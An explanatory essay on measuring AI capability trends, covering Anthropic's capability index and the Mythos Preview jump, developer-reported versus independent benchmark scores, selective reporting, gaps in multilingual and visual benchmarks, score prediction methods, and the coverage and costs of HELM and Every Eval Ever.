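Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. This made the model's score less certain, because small errors near a benchmark's ceiling shift the estimated capability a lot. Other research groups would normally write harder tests and run the model on them, but they could run Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's permission.

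### One jump and three possible slopes

Anthropic used the AECI to check whether its models were improving faster than before. It kept only the strongest configuration of each model and dropped any model that did not set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines to capability over time, one before a chosen model and one after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the dividing point gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

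A single unusual model can produce a range as wide as this. Suppose six record-setting models come out at equal intervals, with capabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. Only the last one departs from a steady gain of one unit per interval. The ratio depends on where the second line starts:

| Second line starts at | Gain per interval before | Gain per interval after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth model (capability 4) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
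| Fourth model (capability 3) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Third model (capability 2) | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

All three ratios describe the same jump, and only later models could show whether it began a faster trend. Anthropic says it does not know whether the trend will continue. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* expresses more concern. It interprets the same chart as showing that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months, and raises the possibility that this is the start of a faster trend.

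Anthropic sensibly checked its result by refitting the index without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index as of each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first comes out. Anthropic describes the slope ratio as relatively stable in these checks, but concedes in its conclusion that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and the method. The upward direction of the bend seems more robust than any particular ratio. Ho and colleagues tried a similar two-line test on simulated data with no speed-up, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

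The error bars on the chart come from 100 refits, each with a random 80% of the benchmarks. They show how much the result depends on which of Anthropic's chosen benchmarks enter the fit, but not how benchmarks it never chose would change the result. Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and acknowledges that using the ones its staff regularly track is also a selection. An outsider could try other public benchmarks but can't rerun the internal ones or judge what they measure.

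The explanation for the bend also depends on private information. Anthropic concluded that using AI had not doubled the pace of the company's progress. Its most direct evidence comes from interviews in which the people responsible for the advances said they had made them without significant help from AI. Anthropic admits that it is "least able to substantiate publicly" this part of its case because the details are sensitive, though it gave more of them to outside reviewers. Its technical staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculates that this less than doubles the pace of overall progress, because research also needs computing power. That calculation depends on an assumed link between researchers' output and progress, which is at least as hard to measure as the capabilities themselves.

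The next model did not settle whether the jump was a one-off. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system card* (2026), dated 28 May, concludes that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. The AECI trend includes only models that set a record, so Opus 4.8 adds no point if its AECI score doesn't exceed Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 system card* (2026), published in June, describes two configurations of one new model. They could add at most one point, since the trend uses only the strongest configuration. Two or three points are still very few for detecting a change of pace.

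### How much of the public record comes from developers

Mythos Preview is an extreme case, but scores from developers are common in public tables. Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two figures for BenchPress that seem to conflict. When describing their data collection, they write that roughly half of the scores come from sources other than the model's developer. In the caption to a chart of the filtered table, they write that about four in five come from the developer's own materials.

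The chart probably uses a broader definition. It sorts the scores into developers' materials, benchmark leaderboards and third-party collections, with no separate category for scores that one developer publishes for a competitor's model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected many such scores from the comparisons in developers' announcements. If the chart counts them as developers' materials, both figures can be right, with about half of the scores coming from the model's own developer, three in ten from another developer and two in ten from leaderboards and third-party collections. The two figures might also describe the table before and after filtering. The released data include a source address for every score, so a count could settle the question. On either figure, at least about half of the scores came from the model's own developer.

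The table also favours a developer's score over an independent one when both exist for the same model and benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos look first to the developer's announcement, then to its system card, technical report and Hugging Face page, and use leaderboards last. The August 2026 version keeps 2,756 alternative scores next to the 8,713 chosen ones, which makes it easier to compare sources.

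Only the developer can produce the scores in some columns. The BenchPress data contain several internal tests, including OpenAI's tests of software engineering and investment banking and Microsoft's PhiBench. Most of these are left out of the main table because too few models have scores on them. An internal OpenAI test of instruction following is in the table, so at least eight models must have scores on it. Outsiders can use these scores to compare OpenAI's models with each other but can't run another company's model on the test.

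Epoch AI relies less on developers. *Included benchmarks*, its list of benchmarks currently in the Capabilities Index, classifies 14 of the 59 as developer-reported. Epoch runs another 13 itself and takes scores for the other 32 from outside leaderboards. All of the developer-reported benchmarks except Cybench came out between 2016 and 2022, including WinoGrande, which set the zero point in the paper by Ho and colleagues. The scores of early models are therefore the hardest to check.

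It is also too late to check some of these scores. Epoch AI runs its own benchmarks only on models it can access, so it has no results of its own for PaLM and Gopher, two large language models for which Google and its laboratory DeepMind never gave outside testers this kind of access. The Capabilities Index leaves out all models from before 2023 because the data are too sparse. Testers can also lose access to a public model, as they did when OpenAI withdrew o1-preview. The same could happen with many other models, since 47 of the 82 models with a recorded status in the filtered BenchPress table are closed.

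### When outsiders repeat a test

The best-documented disagreement between a developer's score and an independent one concerns an earlier Claude model. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch ran the same model on the benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a margin of error of three points. The difference is too large to be explained by chance in Epoch's runs. With a slope of 1, it corresponds to about 0.4 units of capability, which is enough to change the order of the models in the example of the three Claude models.

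Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings. Developers often don't publish the prompt they used or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, so outsiders can't tell exactly where a difference came from. Epoch's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies faults at the services through which testers reach a model as the biggest source of evaluation errors, and these affect new models most. Scaffolds also matter a great deal, especially for weaker models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that switching the testing software can change a score by more than five points, and that repeating a run can change it by one to three.

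An independent score can also be too low. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond should score about 25%, but Epoch measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for one of Mistral's models. These models often answered in the wrong format, which earns no points under Epoch's rules. A developer would probably have noticed and adjusted the prompt. The higher score that resulted might better measure scientific knowledge, since Epoch's score also reflects how well the model follows instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only one case, so it can't show how much developers' scores exceed independent ones on average.

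Outsiders also depend on developers to describe their tests correctly. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had run BenchCAD for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The original text described a grading change that Anthropic had not yet made when it produced the published scores. An outside reader would have had little chance of finding the mistake, because the code was Anthropic's own.

### Publishing only the better score

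A developer can mislead by publishing only some of its scores, even if each one is accurate. Suppose a model with a capability of 2 takes two 50-question tests, and every question has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1. The model should get half the questions right on each test, but by chance it gets 31 right on the first (62%) and 19 on the second (38%). A score of 62% corresponds to a capability of 2 + ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 2.5, and a score of 38% to about 1.5. Both scores together give an estimate of 2, the true value. If the developer publishes only the first score, the estimate is 2.5.

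A model with a true success rate of 50% gets 31 or more out of 50 by luck about 6% of the time. Across 40 such tests, roughly the number in a typical announcement, a developer should expect two or three scores that high. Less selective reporting than in the example also inflates the estimate. If the developer ran ten of these tests and published the best five, the average published score would be about 55% and the estimated capability about 2.2.

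Selective reporting by some developers can also lower the capability estimates of models whose developers report everything. Suppose several models have well-established capabilities from other tests, and their developers publish scores on a new test only when luck has raised the result by half a unit. Because of these high scores, the fitted difficulty of the new test can come out at 1.5 instead of 2. If another model takes only this test and its developer publishes a score of 50%, the index gives that model a capability of 1.5 when it should be 2.

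These scores are missing not at random, but omitting a score doesn't always make the developer look better. *Section 6*, an unofficial summary of the capabilities chapter in the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, because it could not rule out that the questions had been in the training data. If that is right, an inflated score would have misled readers of a benchmark table more than an empty cell.

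### Epoch's test for the effect

Ho and colleagues, three of them at Epoch AI, looked for signs of this problem in their own data by checking whether models looked more capable on the benchmarks that developers report. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had ever published a score on it. Of the 41 benchmarks they classified, 26 met that definition and 15 did not.

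The unreported benchmarks were newer and harder on average, so Ho and colleagues kept only benchmarks created from 2024 onwards. That left nine reported benchmarks, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. They compared these with the ten unreported benchmarks that had scores for the most models. They fitted capability scores separately for each group, with one benchmark in both to keep the scores on the same scale. They repeated the comparison with a different shared benchmark each time.

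On average, models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. Ho and colleagues describe this as a sixth of a year's progress, a figure consistent with the faster pace they measured after April 2024. At their overall average of 0.55 units a year, it is slightly more than a fifth of a year's progress.

Ho and colleagues then checked whether a gap of this size could arise by chance. For each shared benchmark, they randomly split the remaining benchmarks into two equal groups 100 times and measured the gap between the groups. The p-values, the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one, ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22. The test therefore showed no statistically significant sign of optimisation or selective reporting.

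This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect. If the random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, a true gap of 0.2 to 0.3 units, or about four to six months of average progress, would probably have been significant. The measured gap was about two or three months, which the test can't distinguish from no gap at all. Even a significant gap would have been hard to interpret, because the groups cover different subjects. The reported benchmarks lean towards mathematics, coding and using a computer, while the others include games and creative writing.

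The test is also a poor guide to omissions like those in the two-test example, because it classifies whole benchmarks instead of individual scores. If some developer had once published a score on each of those two benchmarks, both would count as reported, even if a second developer hid its 38%. The test also doesn't use mainly self-reported scores. Epoch itself ran at least three of the nine reported benchmarks. If a developer reported a higher score than Epoch measured on one of those, as Anthropic did with 65% against Epoch's 55% on another benchmark, the developer's score would not enter the data.

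It would also miss a benefit that all models share equally. If every developer trains on questions similar to those in a benchmark and gains half a unit, the item response model can lower the benchmark's difficulty by half a unit and leave every capability estimate unchanged. Only an advantage that some models have and others lack can create a gap between the two groups. To find such a gap, Ho and colleagues needed models with scores on the unreported benchmarks, and those scores usually have to come from outsiders who can run the models.

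## Missing languages and missing image and video tasks

Even AI models that anyone can run tend to have few scores in languages other than English or on tasks with images and video, partly because few such tests exist. A test that nobody has written has no column in a score table, so the fill rate doesn't count it as missing, and a table with no Swahili tests could be 100% full.

### Counting the benchmarks

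The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues lists 39 benchmarks, one more than were used in its fit. Three consist entirely of images or video: GeoBench, which asks a model to name the country shown in a photograph; the Visual Physics Comprehension Test; and Video-MME, the only one with video. Two more, OSWorld and OSUniverse, test whether a model can operate a computer, and some ScienceQA questions include pictures. None of the 39 is designed to test a language other than English. These shares may have changed because the index has since grown. Epoch AI's overview of the index gives a total of 41 benchmarks, but its list of included benchmarks has 59.

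The filtered BenchPress table of May 2026 has 133 benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos class 12 of them as multimodal and vision, and two that they class as mathematics, MathVista and MathVision, also use pictures. At least nine benchmarks test human languages other than English. Four are in Chinese (C-Eval, Chinese-SimpleQA, CLUEWSC and BrowseComp-ZH), and five combine several languages (MGSM, MMMLU, MT-AIME2024, Global PIQA and Multi-IF). No language besides English and Chinese has a benchmark of its own. Three other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Multilingual, have names that suggest human languages but cover programming languages.

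| | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | BenchPress, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 39 | 133 |
| Entirely images or video | 3 | 14 |
| Video only | 1 | 2 |
| Operating a computer | 2 | 1 |
| Several human languages | 0 | at least 5 |
| Chinese | 0 | at least 4 |

The language counts are based on the benchmarks' names. The sample benchmark record in Zeng and Papailiopoulos has a field for image input but none for language.

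On average, a benchmark has scores from about 35 of the 179 models in the 2025 paper and about 20 of the 84 models in BenchPress. The visual and non-English benchmarks in BenchPress probably have scores from fewer models than average, because most of the filled cells are in mathematics, coding, tool use and general knowledge. Each still has scores from at least eight models, the filter's minimum.

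That filter tends to exclude specialised tests and models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had 304 benchmarks after merging near-duplicates, and the filter kept only 133. It would exclude a Vietnamese reading test that seven models had taken. It would also exclude a model built for Vietnamese with scores on 14 benchmarks, because it requires 15. Epoch AI requires only four evaluations per model, but that would still exclude a model with scores on only three Vietnamese tests.

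A filled cell in a benchmark table can also hide poor performance in some languages. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in each of ten languages, but tables usually report one average score. A model that solves 90% of the problems in eight languages and 50% in the other two scores 82%, the same as a model that solves 82% in each language.

### Why few tests exist

The world has more than 7,000 languages, according to *Performance Prediction via Bayesian Matrix Factorisation for Multilingual Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Schram, Beck and Cohn, 2023). Testing translation among 7,000 languages would take about 49 million tests, one for each ordered pair. *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2020) calls it infeasible to collect good test sets for every combination of task, language and subject. *Beyond Static Models and Test Sets* (Ahuja, Dandapat and colleagues,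 2022) points out that the multilingual models of the time supported around 100 languages, while most multilingual benchmarks covered only a handful, with little linguistic diversity.

Writing the questions takes most of the effort. If a native speaker needs 20 minutes to write and check each one, a 500-question test takes about 167 hours per language, or nearly 17,000 hours for 100 languages, not counting the time to run models.

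Translating an existing test is much cheaper than writing a new one. MT-AIME2024, for example, has 30 competition problems in 55 languages, for a total of 1,650 items. But translations vary in quality, and a bad one lowers the score of every model that takes the test. If a model can solve 80% of the original questions and translation errors make a tenth of the questions unanswerable, it scores 72%. On an item response curve with a slope of 1, that drop equals about 0.4 units of capability, and it looks the same as a weakness in that language. A faulty test can therefore do more harm than an empty cell, because readers treat its score as a valid measurement.

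Translated benchmarks also keep the subject matter of the original. MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, an English collection of exam questions that includes American law and history. A Hindi speaker learns little from it about whether a model understands Indian law.

### Empty cells and impossible cells

If an old language model has no score on a Swahili test, evaluators can still run the test, provided the model is available. The model will probably do badly, but the score will be real. A text-only model can't take Video-MME because it can't receive video, so no amount of spending on evaluation would produce the missing score.

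An item response model will impute a score for a text-only model on a visual benchmark even though the text-only model cannot process the visual inputs. If the text-only model has a capability of 2 and the benchmark has a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 1, the imputed score is 38%. At best, this estimates how a similar model with vision would have scored, but no such model existed.

Entering zero instead makes sense for tracking which tasks AI systems could do in a given year. But the trend line might then jump when the first model to accept images goes from 0% to 40% on the visual benchmark, even if its text scores barely change. For measuring general capability, it is safer to leave the cell out of the fit, although the visual record then starts later than the text record. Whoever compiles the table has to mark the cells for tasks a model cannot attempt, because they otherwise look the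 same as cells for tests nobody has run.

Text-only models can answer only part of some tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists. BenchPress has a separate column for HLE Text, which has 2,158. The other 342 presumably include images. A text-only model that scored 30% on HLE Text would score about 26% on the full exam if it got the other 342 wrong. Entering 30% in the full exam's column would overstate its score, and entering 26% would treat its inability to process images as a lack of knowledge.

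### Predicting scores in other languages

Schram and colleagues tried to estimate results for languages instead of measuring them. They built six tables, one per language task, with source languages as rows and target languages as columns. In the translation table, each cell holds the quality of translation from the row language into the column language. In the parsing table, which covers the analysis of grammatical structure, each cell holds the score of a system trained on the row language and tested on the column language. Five of the tables describe a single system each, and the sixth averages two. The method therefore estimates missing results across languages for a fixed system, whereas a capability index requires estimates across AI models.

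Schram and colleagues used matrix factorisation, which assumes that a few hidden factors explain the whole table. Suppose there is one factor, and a system scores 30 from English into German, 20 from English into Finnish and 24 from French into German. French into Finnish should then score 24 × 20 / 30 = 16. Schram and colleagues used 10 to 30 factors. Each language has one list of numbers as a source and another as a target, and multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the predicted score. Some versions also used features of the languages and data, such as the amount of training data, the average sentence length and six measures of how distant two languages are.

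The Bayesian version draws many plausible sets of lists by simulation instead of choosing one best set, and each set gives a prediction for the empty cell. The estimate is the average of these predictions, and its 95% credible interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of them.

To test the predictions, Schram and colleagues hid a random share of the known scores, about a fifth in five of the six tables. They compared the results with those of NLPerf, the method from *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, which uses decision trees to predict a score from the features alone. These are the held-out errors with 20 factors and added features, given as the root mean square error, a typical miss that counts large misses more heavily:

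| Task | NLPerf | Ordinary factorisation | Bayesian factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of Wikipedia text | 2.49 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Translation into English, with transfer | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| Parsing | 6.23 | 2.25 | 2.92 |
| Tagging parts of speech | 7.44 | 3.86 | 6.17 |
| Linking names to database entries | 7.44 | 5.33 | 4.87 |
| Matching words between two languages | 8.78 | 10.80 | 9.20 |

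The tasks use different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a row. Ordinary factorisation beat NLPerf on five tasks and cut the parsing error by 64%. The Bayesian version, which gives the paper its title, was less accurate than the ordinary one on four tasks and less accurate than NLPerf on two. It could also be unstable, with an error of 23 on tagging when it used 10 factors and no added features. Its advantage is that it gives an interval, which tends to be wide where a language has few known scores.

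Factorisation did worst on word matching, which had the smallest table and the largest share of empty cells (95 of 225). Schram and colleagues suspect that the small table and the small number of available features caused this.

Hiding cells at random also makes the test easier than the real problem. Three of the six tables had no empty cells and a fourth had only 14, so a hidden score usually had many known neighbours in its row and column. A language without tests has no known scores at all. Schram and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the parsing table, in which they hid every score for one language at a time:

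| Parsing | NLPerf | Ordinary factorisation | Bayesian factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cells hidden | 6.23 | 2.25 | 2.92 |
| New language as the one to parse | 10.62 | 6.78 | 10.68 |
| New language as the one for training | 8.08 | 11.16 | 13.04 |

The error of ordinary factorisation was three times as large when the language to parse was new, and five times as large when the training language was new. With no scores to learn from, a new language's list of numbers stays close to its random starting values, and only the added features carry information about it. NLPerf, which relies on features anyway, lost less accuracy and was the best method for new training languages. The good results in the first table therefore apply to languages that already have some scores.

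Some real scores fell outside the credible intervals, including the word-matching score for French and English, where few of the known scores covered translation from French into other languages. Adding features usually narrowed the intervals, but it widened the one for translation from Hindi into English. Hindi had the longest average sentences in the data, so the method had no similar case to learn from.

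Schram and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to apply factorisation to massively multilingual language models, in which it did worse than decision trees. Capital One's later paper, *Predicting language model performance on multilingual tasks*, describes ProxyLM, which uses small models to predict how a larger one will do, and reports that this made evaluation up to 37 times faster. This saves computing time, but someone still has to write a test in each language for the small models to take. Ahuja and colleagues had proposed performance prediction as a remedy for the narrow choice of languages in benchmarks, but the parsing results suggest that it works worst for the languages that need it most. A few real scores in each new language would probably help more than a better prediction formula.

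### From text scores to visual ones

The same family of methods can fill gaps between visual tests. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (2024) applies these methods to a table of models and vision-language datasets, and uses simulation to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. Every dataset in that table involves images, so a model's known scores already reflect how well it handles them, whereas most of the evidence about a model in a general index comes from text.

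Ho and colleagues' one-number model of capability mispredicted some scores. On GeoBench, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. They regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and less on images, and that Google DeepMind does the reverse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analyzed nearly the same data and found a similar pattern, a second factor that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics and is common in Claude models.

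For example, suppose two models each have a capability of 2, and a visual benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. Both models get an imputed score of 73%. If one is half a unit better with images than its text scores suggest and the other is half a unit worse, their real scores would be 82% and 62%, but the table would show them as tied.

Errors for truly empty cells are probably somewhat larger than those Ho and colleagues found. Their fit included the GeoBench scores, which had already moved each model's estimated capability a little towards its visual result. There is no such correction for a model without any visual test scores.

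Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores on each of 43 benchmarks after hiding all the others in its category, and the error did not change significantly (p = 0.83 for percentage errors and 0.73 for errors in points). If this held for vision, text scores would be a reasonable guide to vision scores, but the test pooled all subjects and could easily have missed a difference confined to a few visual benchmarks. The error did rise significantly when they hid the benchmarks whose scores closely tracked the target's. Accurate prediction therefore depends on whether the table contains a benchmark whose scores track the missing one's, whatever its category.

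Visual benchmarks also differ in how closely they are tied to general capability. In the BenchPress analysis, Vibe-Eval, a set of questions about images, is among the five benchmarks most closely tied to it, while OmniDocBench 1.5, which tests the reading of document pages, is among the five least closely tied. Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated these ties after filling in the missing scores with their own method, which assumes that a few factors explain all the scores, so the figures for benchmarks with few reported scores partly reflect that assumption.

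Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation is 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. This modest difference supports using one number for general capability. However, some pairs may have as few as five models in common, and neither median is specific to vision. Including both old and new models also raises these correlations. If newer models are better at nearly everything, almost any two benchmarks will rank a 2026 model above a 2023 one. They can still rank two models released in the same month differently, which is often the comparison a reader wants from an imputed score.

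### What a general trend line describes

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also base the unit of their scale on an English text test, by fixing the slope of WinoGrande at 1. Their frontier trend of 0.55 units a year therefore mainly measures progress on English text, and it describes other languages and images only if progress there keeps the same pace.

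An item response model with a single capability can fit visual benchmark scores well even if ability with images improves more slowly than general capability. Suppose general capability rises from 0 to 1 to 2 over two years, while ability with images rises half as fast, from 0 to 0.5 to 1. On a visual benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1 on the image scale, the scores would be 27%, 38% and 50%. The single-capability model can reproduce these scores exactly by giving the benchmark a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 0.5. The index still rises by one unit a year, and the visual benchmark looks like a test with a wide mix of easy and hard questions. Only differences between models, such as those on GeoBench, show up as errors in the fit.

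The GeoBench differences are in level, not pace. If Claude models were always half a unit weaker with images than with text, their visual and text trends would have the same slope. The frontier is more complicated because the record can pass from one developer to another. Suppose developer A's best model has a capability of 2 on text and 2.5 on images. A year later, developer B takes the text record with a model that reaches 3 on text and 2.6 on images, while A's new model reaches 2.8 and 3.3. The text frontier has risen by 1 unit. The image capability of the text record holders has risen by only 0.1, although the best image capability of any model has risen by 0.8. A visual trend therefore has to use the models that held the visual record.

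Comparing the pace of progress would require separate fits. Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, two subjects with plenty of scores. A visual index would have a short history, since the three wholly visual benchmarks in the 2025 paper came out between May 2024 and March 2025. Evaluators could run older models on them, but only as far back as the first models that accept images. The 2025 data have no column for languages other than English, so reanalyzing them could not show whether progress in those languages is faster or slower.

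## HELM and Every Eval Ever, or running and pooling the missing evaluations

The simplest way to fill an empty cell is to run the model on the benchmark and record the score. This requires no item response curve and no guess about why the cell was empty. Stanford University's HELM did this for 30 language models in 2022 and produced a small, nearly full table. Every Eval Ever, a newer project, collects results that others have already produced, and its table is very large but almost empty.

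### Thirty models under the same conditions

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) covers 30 models from 12 organisations and 16 core scenarios. A scenario is a task in a particular subject area and language, such as answering questions about news in English. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models explain the remaining gaps.

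The 17.9% was a generous count because it included any result that anyone had published for a model, under any conditions. In their original papers, Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic were not evaluated on any of the same datasets. Several other models, including Yandex's YaLM, had no public results as far as the group knew.

The existing scores were often not comparable. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some researchers had trained their model further before testing it, while others had only given it a prompt. Small differences in the prompt can move one model's score on one scenario from 30% to 80%. HELM gave every model the same simple prompts with five worked examples, so it replaced the old scores as well as filling the gaps. But a uniform prompt suits some models better than others, and Liang and colleagues concede that a model that did poorly in HELM might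 do well under different conditions.

The project also covered 26 more specialised scenarios and took 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario. It cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models, plus about 19,500 GPU hours for downloadable models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, estimates the total cost at roughly $100,000, or about $20 per run.

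The 96% fill rate also depends on which models are included. HELM left out PaLM and Gopher, which the group expected to be quite accurate. Adding two empty rows for them would lower the rate to 90%.

HELM was meant to keep growing with new models and scenarios, and its later leaderboards are less full. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a score table from them to test BenchPress. They hid some of the known scores, and the tool's predictions were typically within three points of them. The table has 83 models, 207 benchmarks and 9,776 scores, so 57% of it is filled. It leaves out models and benchmarks with few scores, so the complete leaderboards are probably emptier. One likely reason for the gaps is that HELM now has lighter versions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes HELM Lite as having ten scenarios and needing much less computing than the full set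 of 42. A model tested only on HELM Lite has no scores in many of the other columns.

Between May and August 2026, the filtered BenchPress table gained 2,301 scores, nearly doubling its total. Its fill rate still fell from 23% to 15%, because the table grew from 84 models and 133 benchmarks to 129 models and 253 benchmarks.

### Pooling results that already exist

Many evaluations that look missing from a table do exist in a paper, on a leaderboard or in somebody's log files. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common format for such results and a public database to hold them. Each record describes one run of one model. It identifies who produced the result and whether they developed the model. It also lists the model, how the tester accessed it, settings such as the temperature, and each score with its scale and whether higher is better. An optional second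 file holds every question with the model's answer and mark. Contributors can leave out details they don't know. Conversion programs translate the output of three common testing packages and more than a dozen leaderboards, so most contributors don't have to write records by hand.

By May 2026 the database had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. A table of every model against every benchmark would have 50.5 million cells, so the results fill less than 0.5% of it. IBM Research, one of the project's partners, says in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that the project "doesn't quite live up to its name yet".

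Some of the emptiness is only bookkeeping. The list of most-tested models has one entry for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" with 610 results and another for "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with 604. It also has an entry called "Human", with 545. IBM Research adds that many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones. Smaller tables are fuller, including that of *Evaluation Cards*, a related reporting tool, but none of the pooled ones comes near HELM:

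| Table | Models | Benchmarks | Results | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM core scenarios, before HELM | 30 | 16 | about 86 | 17.9% |
| HELM core scenarios, 2022 | 30 | 16 | about 461 | 96.0% |
| HELM leaderboards, filtered for BenchPress | 83 | 207 | 9,776 | 57% |
| Every Eval Ever, complete | 22,235 | 2,273 | about 230,000 | under 0.5% |
| *Evaluation Cards* | 5,816 | 635 | 101,843 | at most 2.8% |
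| Every Eval Ever, filtered for BenchPress | 653 | 498 | 24,879 | 7.7% |

The filled cells are also unevenly spread. Hugging Face supplied 27,444 of the results, one for each of 4,574 models on each of the six benchmarks in its Open LLM Leaderboard. A model with only those six scores has six filled cells in a row of 2,273. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by contrast, has 4,443 results. Five companies made 23 of the 24 most-tested AI systems.

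Pooling saves money when two groups would otherwise run the same test, but it can't supply scores that nobody has measured. It also can't correct for why scores are missing. If a laboratory withholds a poor result, the database will lack it too.

### Two scores for one cell

A pooled database often has several scores for the same model on the same benchmark. For example, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU's exam questions because HELM and another testing program ran the test differently. On an item response curve with a slope of 1, the difference is about 0.6 units of capability, which is more than Ho and colleagues estimate the frontier advances in a year.

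BenchPress picks one main score, while Every Eval Ever keeps both, each with its own identifier and the name of the testing program. Its maintainers do not decide which of two valid runs is right. They also never edit or delete an accepted record. They add a correction as a new record linked to the old one, and attach a note to a faulty record saying it has been withdrawn. Old analyses can therefore be repeated, but anyone who wants a single score per cell must decide how to get it. Averaging the two LLaMA scores, for example, would give 56%, which neither program measured.

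The records often lack the details needed to explain a conflict. About 99% of the results omit the service that ran the model. Across the database's 31 reporting formats, an average of 23% of results include the temperature.

Two scores for the same measure may not be comparable. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower values are better. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama-2-7B gets 5.5 on one collection of Wikipedia text when the program averages over tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 8.8 when it averages over words, even though the model's predictions are identical. A table that put both numbers in a single "perplexity" column would wrongly suggest that one result was better.

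### What ten older models would cost

Backfilling is cheap for ordinary question-and-answer tests. Batzner and colleagues assume a benchmark of 1,000 questions, with about 100 tokens in each question and 20 in each answer. One run on a mid-priced model, with a second model marking the answers, costs $0.96. Repeating all 230,000 results in the database would cost about $221,000 at that price, and between $4,000 and $368,000 at other models' prices. Filling the other 50 million cells would cost $48 million, but few people would want most of those scores.

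Reasoning models cost more because they write long chains of intermediate steps. If the same mid-priced model wrote 5,000 tokens per question, at $15 per million tokens, one run would cost about $75.

Agent benchmarks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are even more expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on nine models and nine benchmarks, an average of nearly $500 per cell. One run of GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and other tools, costs between $7.80 and $2,829 depending on the model, the scaffold and the number of tokens. PaperBench, in which an agent reproduces 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500.

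One can use these prices to calculate the cost of backfilling ten older models on a single benchmark. The last column assumes eight runs per model because agents' results vary between runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a customer-service benchmark on which success fell from 60% for a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight runs.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten models, one run each | Ten models, eight runs each |
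|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short questions | $0.96 | $10 | $77 |
| The same with long reasoning | $75 | $750 | $6,000 |
| CORE-Bench Hard, average of six set-ups | $190 | $1,900 | $15,200 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, most expensive set-up | $1,600 | $16,000 | $128,000 |
| GAIA, most expensive set-up | $2,829 | $28,300 | $226,000 |
| PaperBench | $9,500 | $95,000 | $760,000 |

Older models can cost more to run than newer ones. CORE-Bench Hard asks an agent to reproduce the results of 45 published papers. With Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $332 and scored 42%, while its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, cost $87 and scored 78%.

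Testing models on only part of a benchmark would reduce the cost. For question sets like those in HELM, researchers have cut the computing 100-fold or more and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the largest reduction so far is between 2-fold and 3.5-fold, from keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of past attempts solved. That method may not help with backfilling, because an old model would probably fail nearly all the tasks that today's agents find moderately hard and score near zero.

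Sharing results would also help, but perhaps less than its supporters claim. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined. Using a result twice halves the cost, about the same saving as the weakest agent method already achieves. The claim is more plausible for tests like PaperBench, which nobody has found a general way to shorten.

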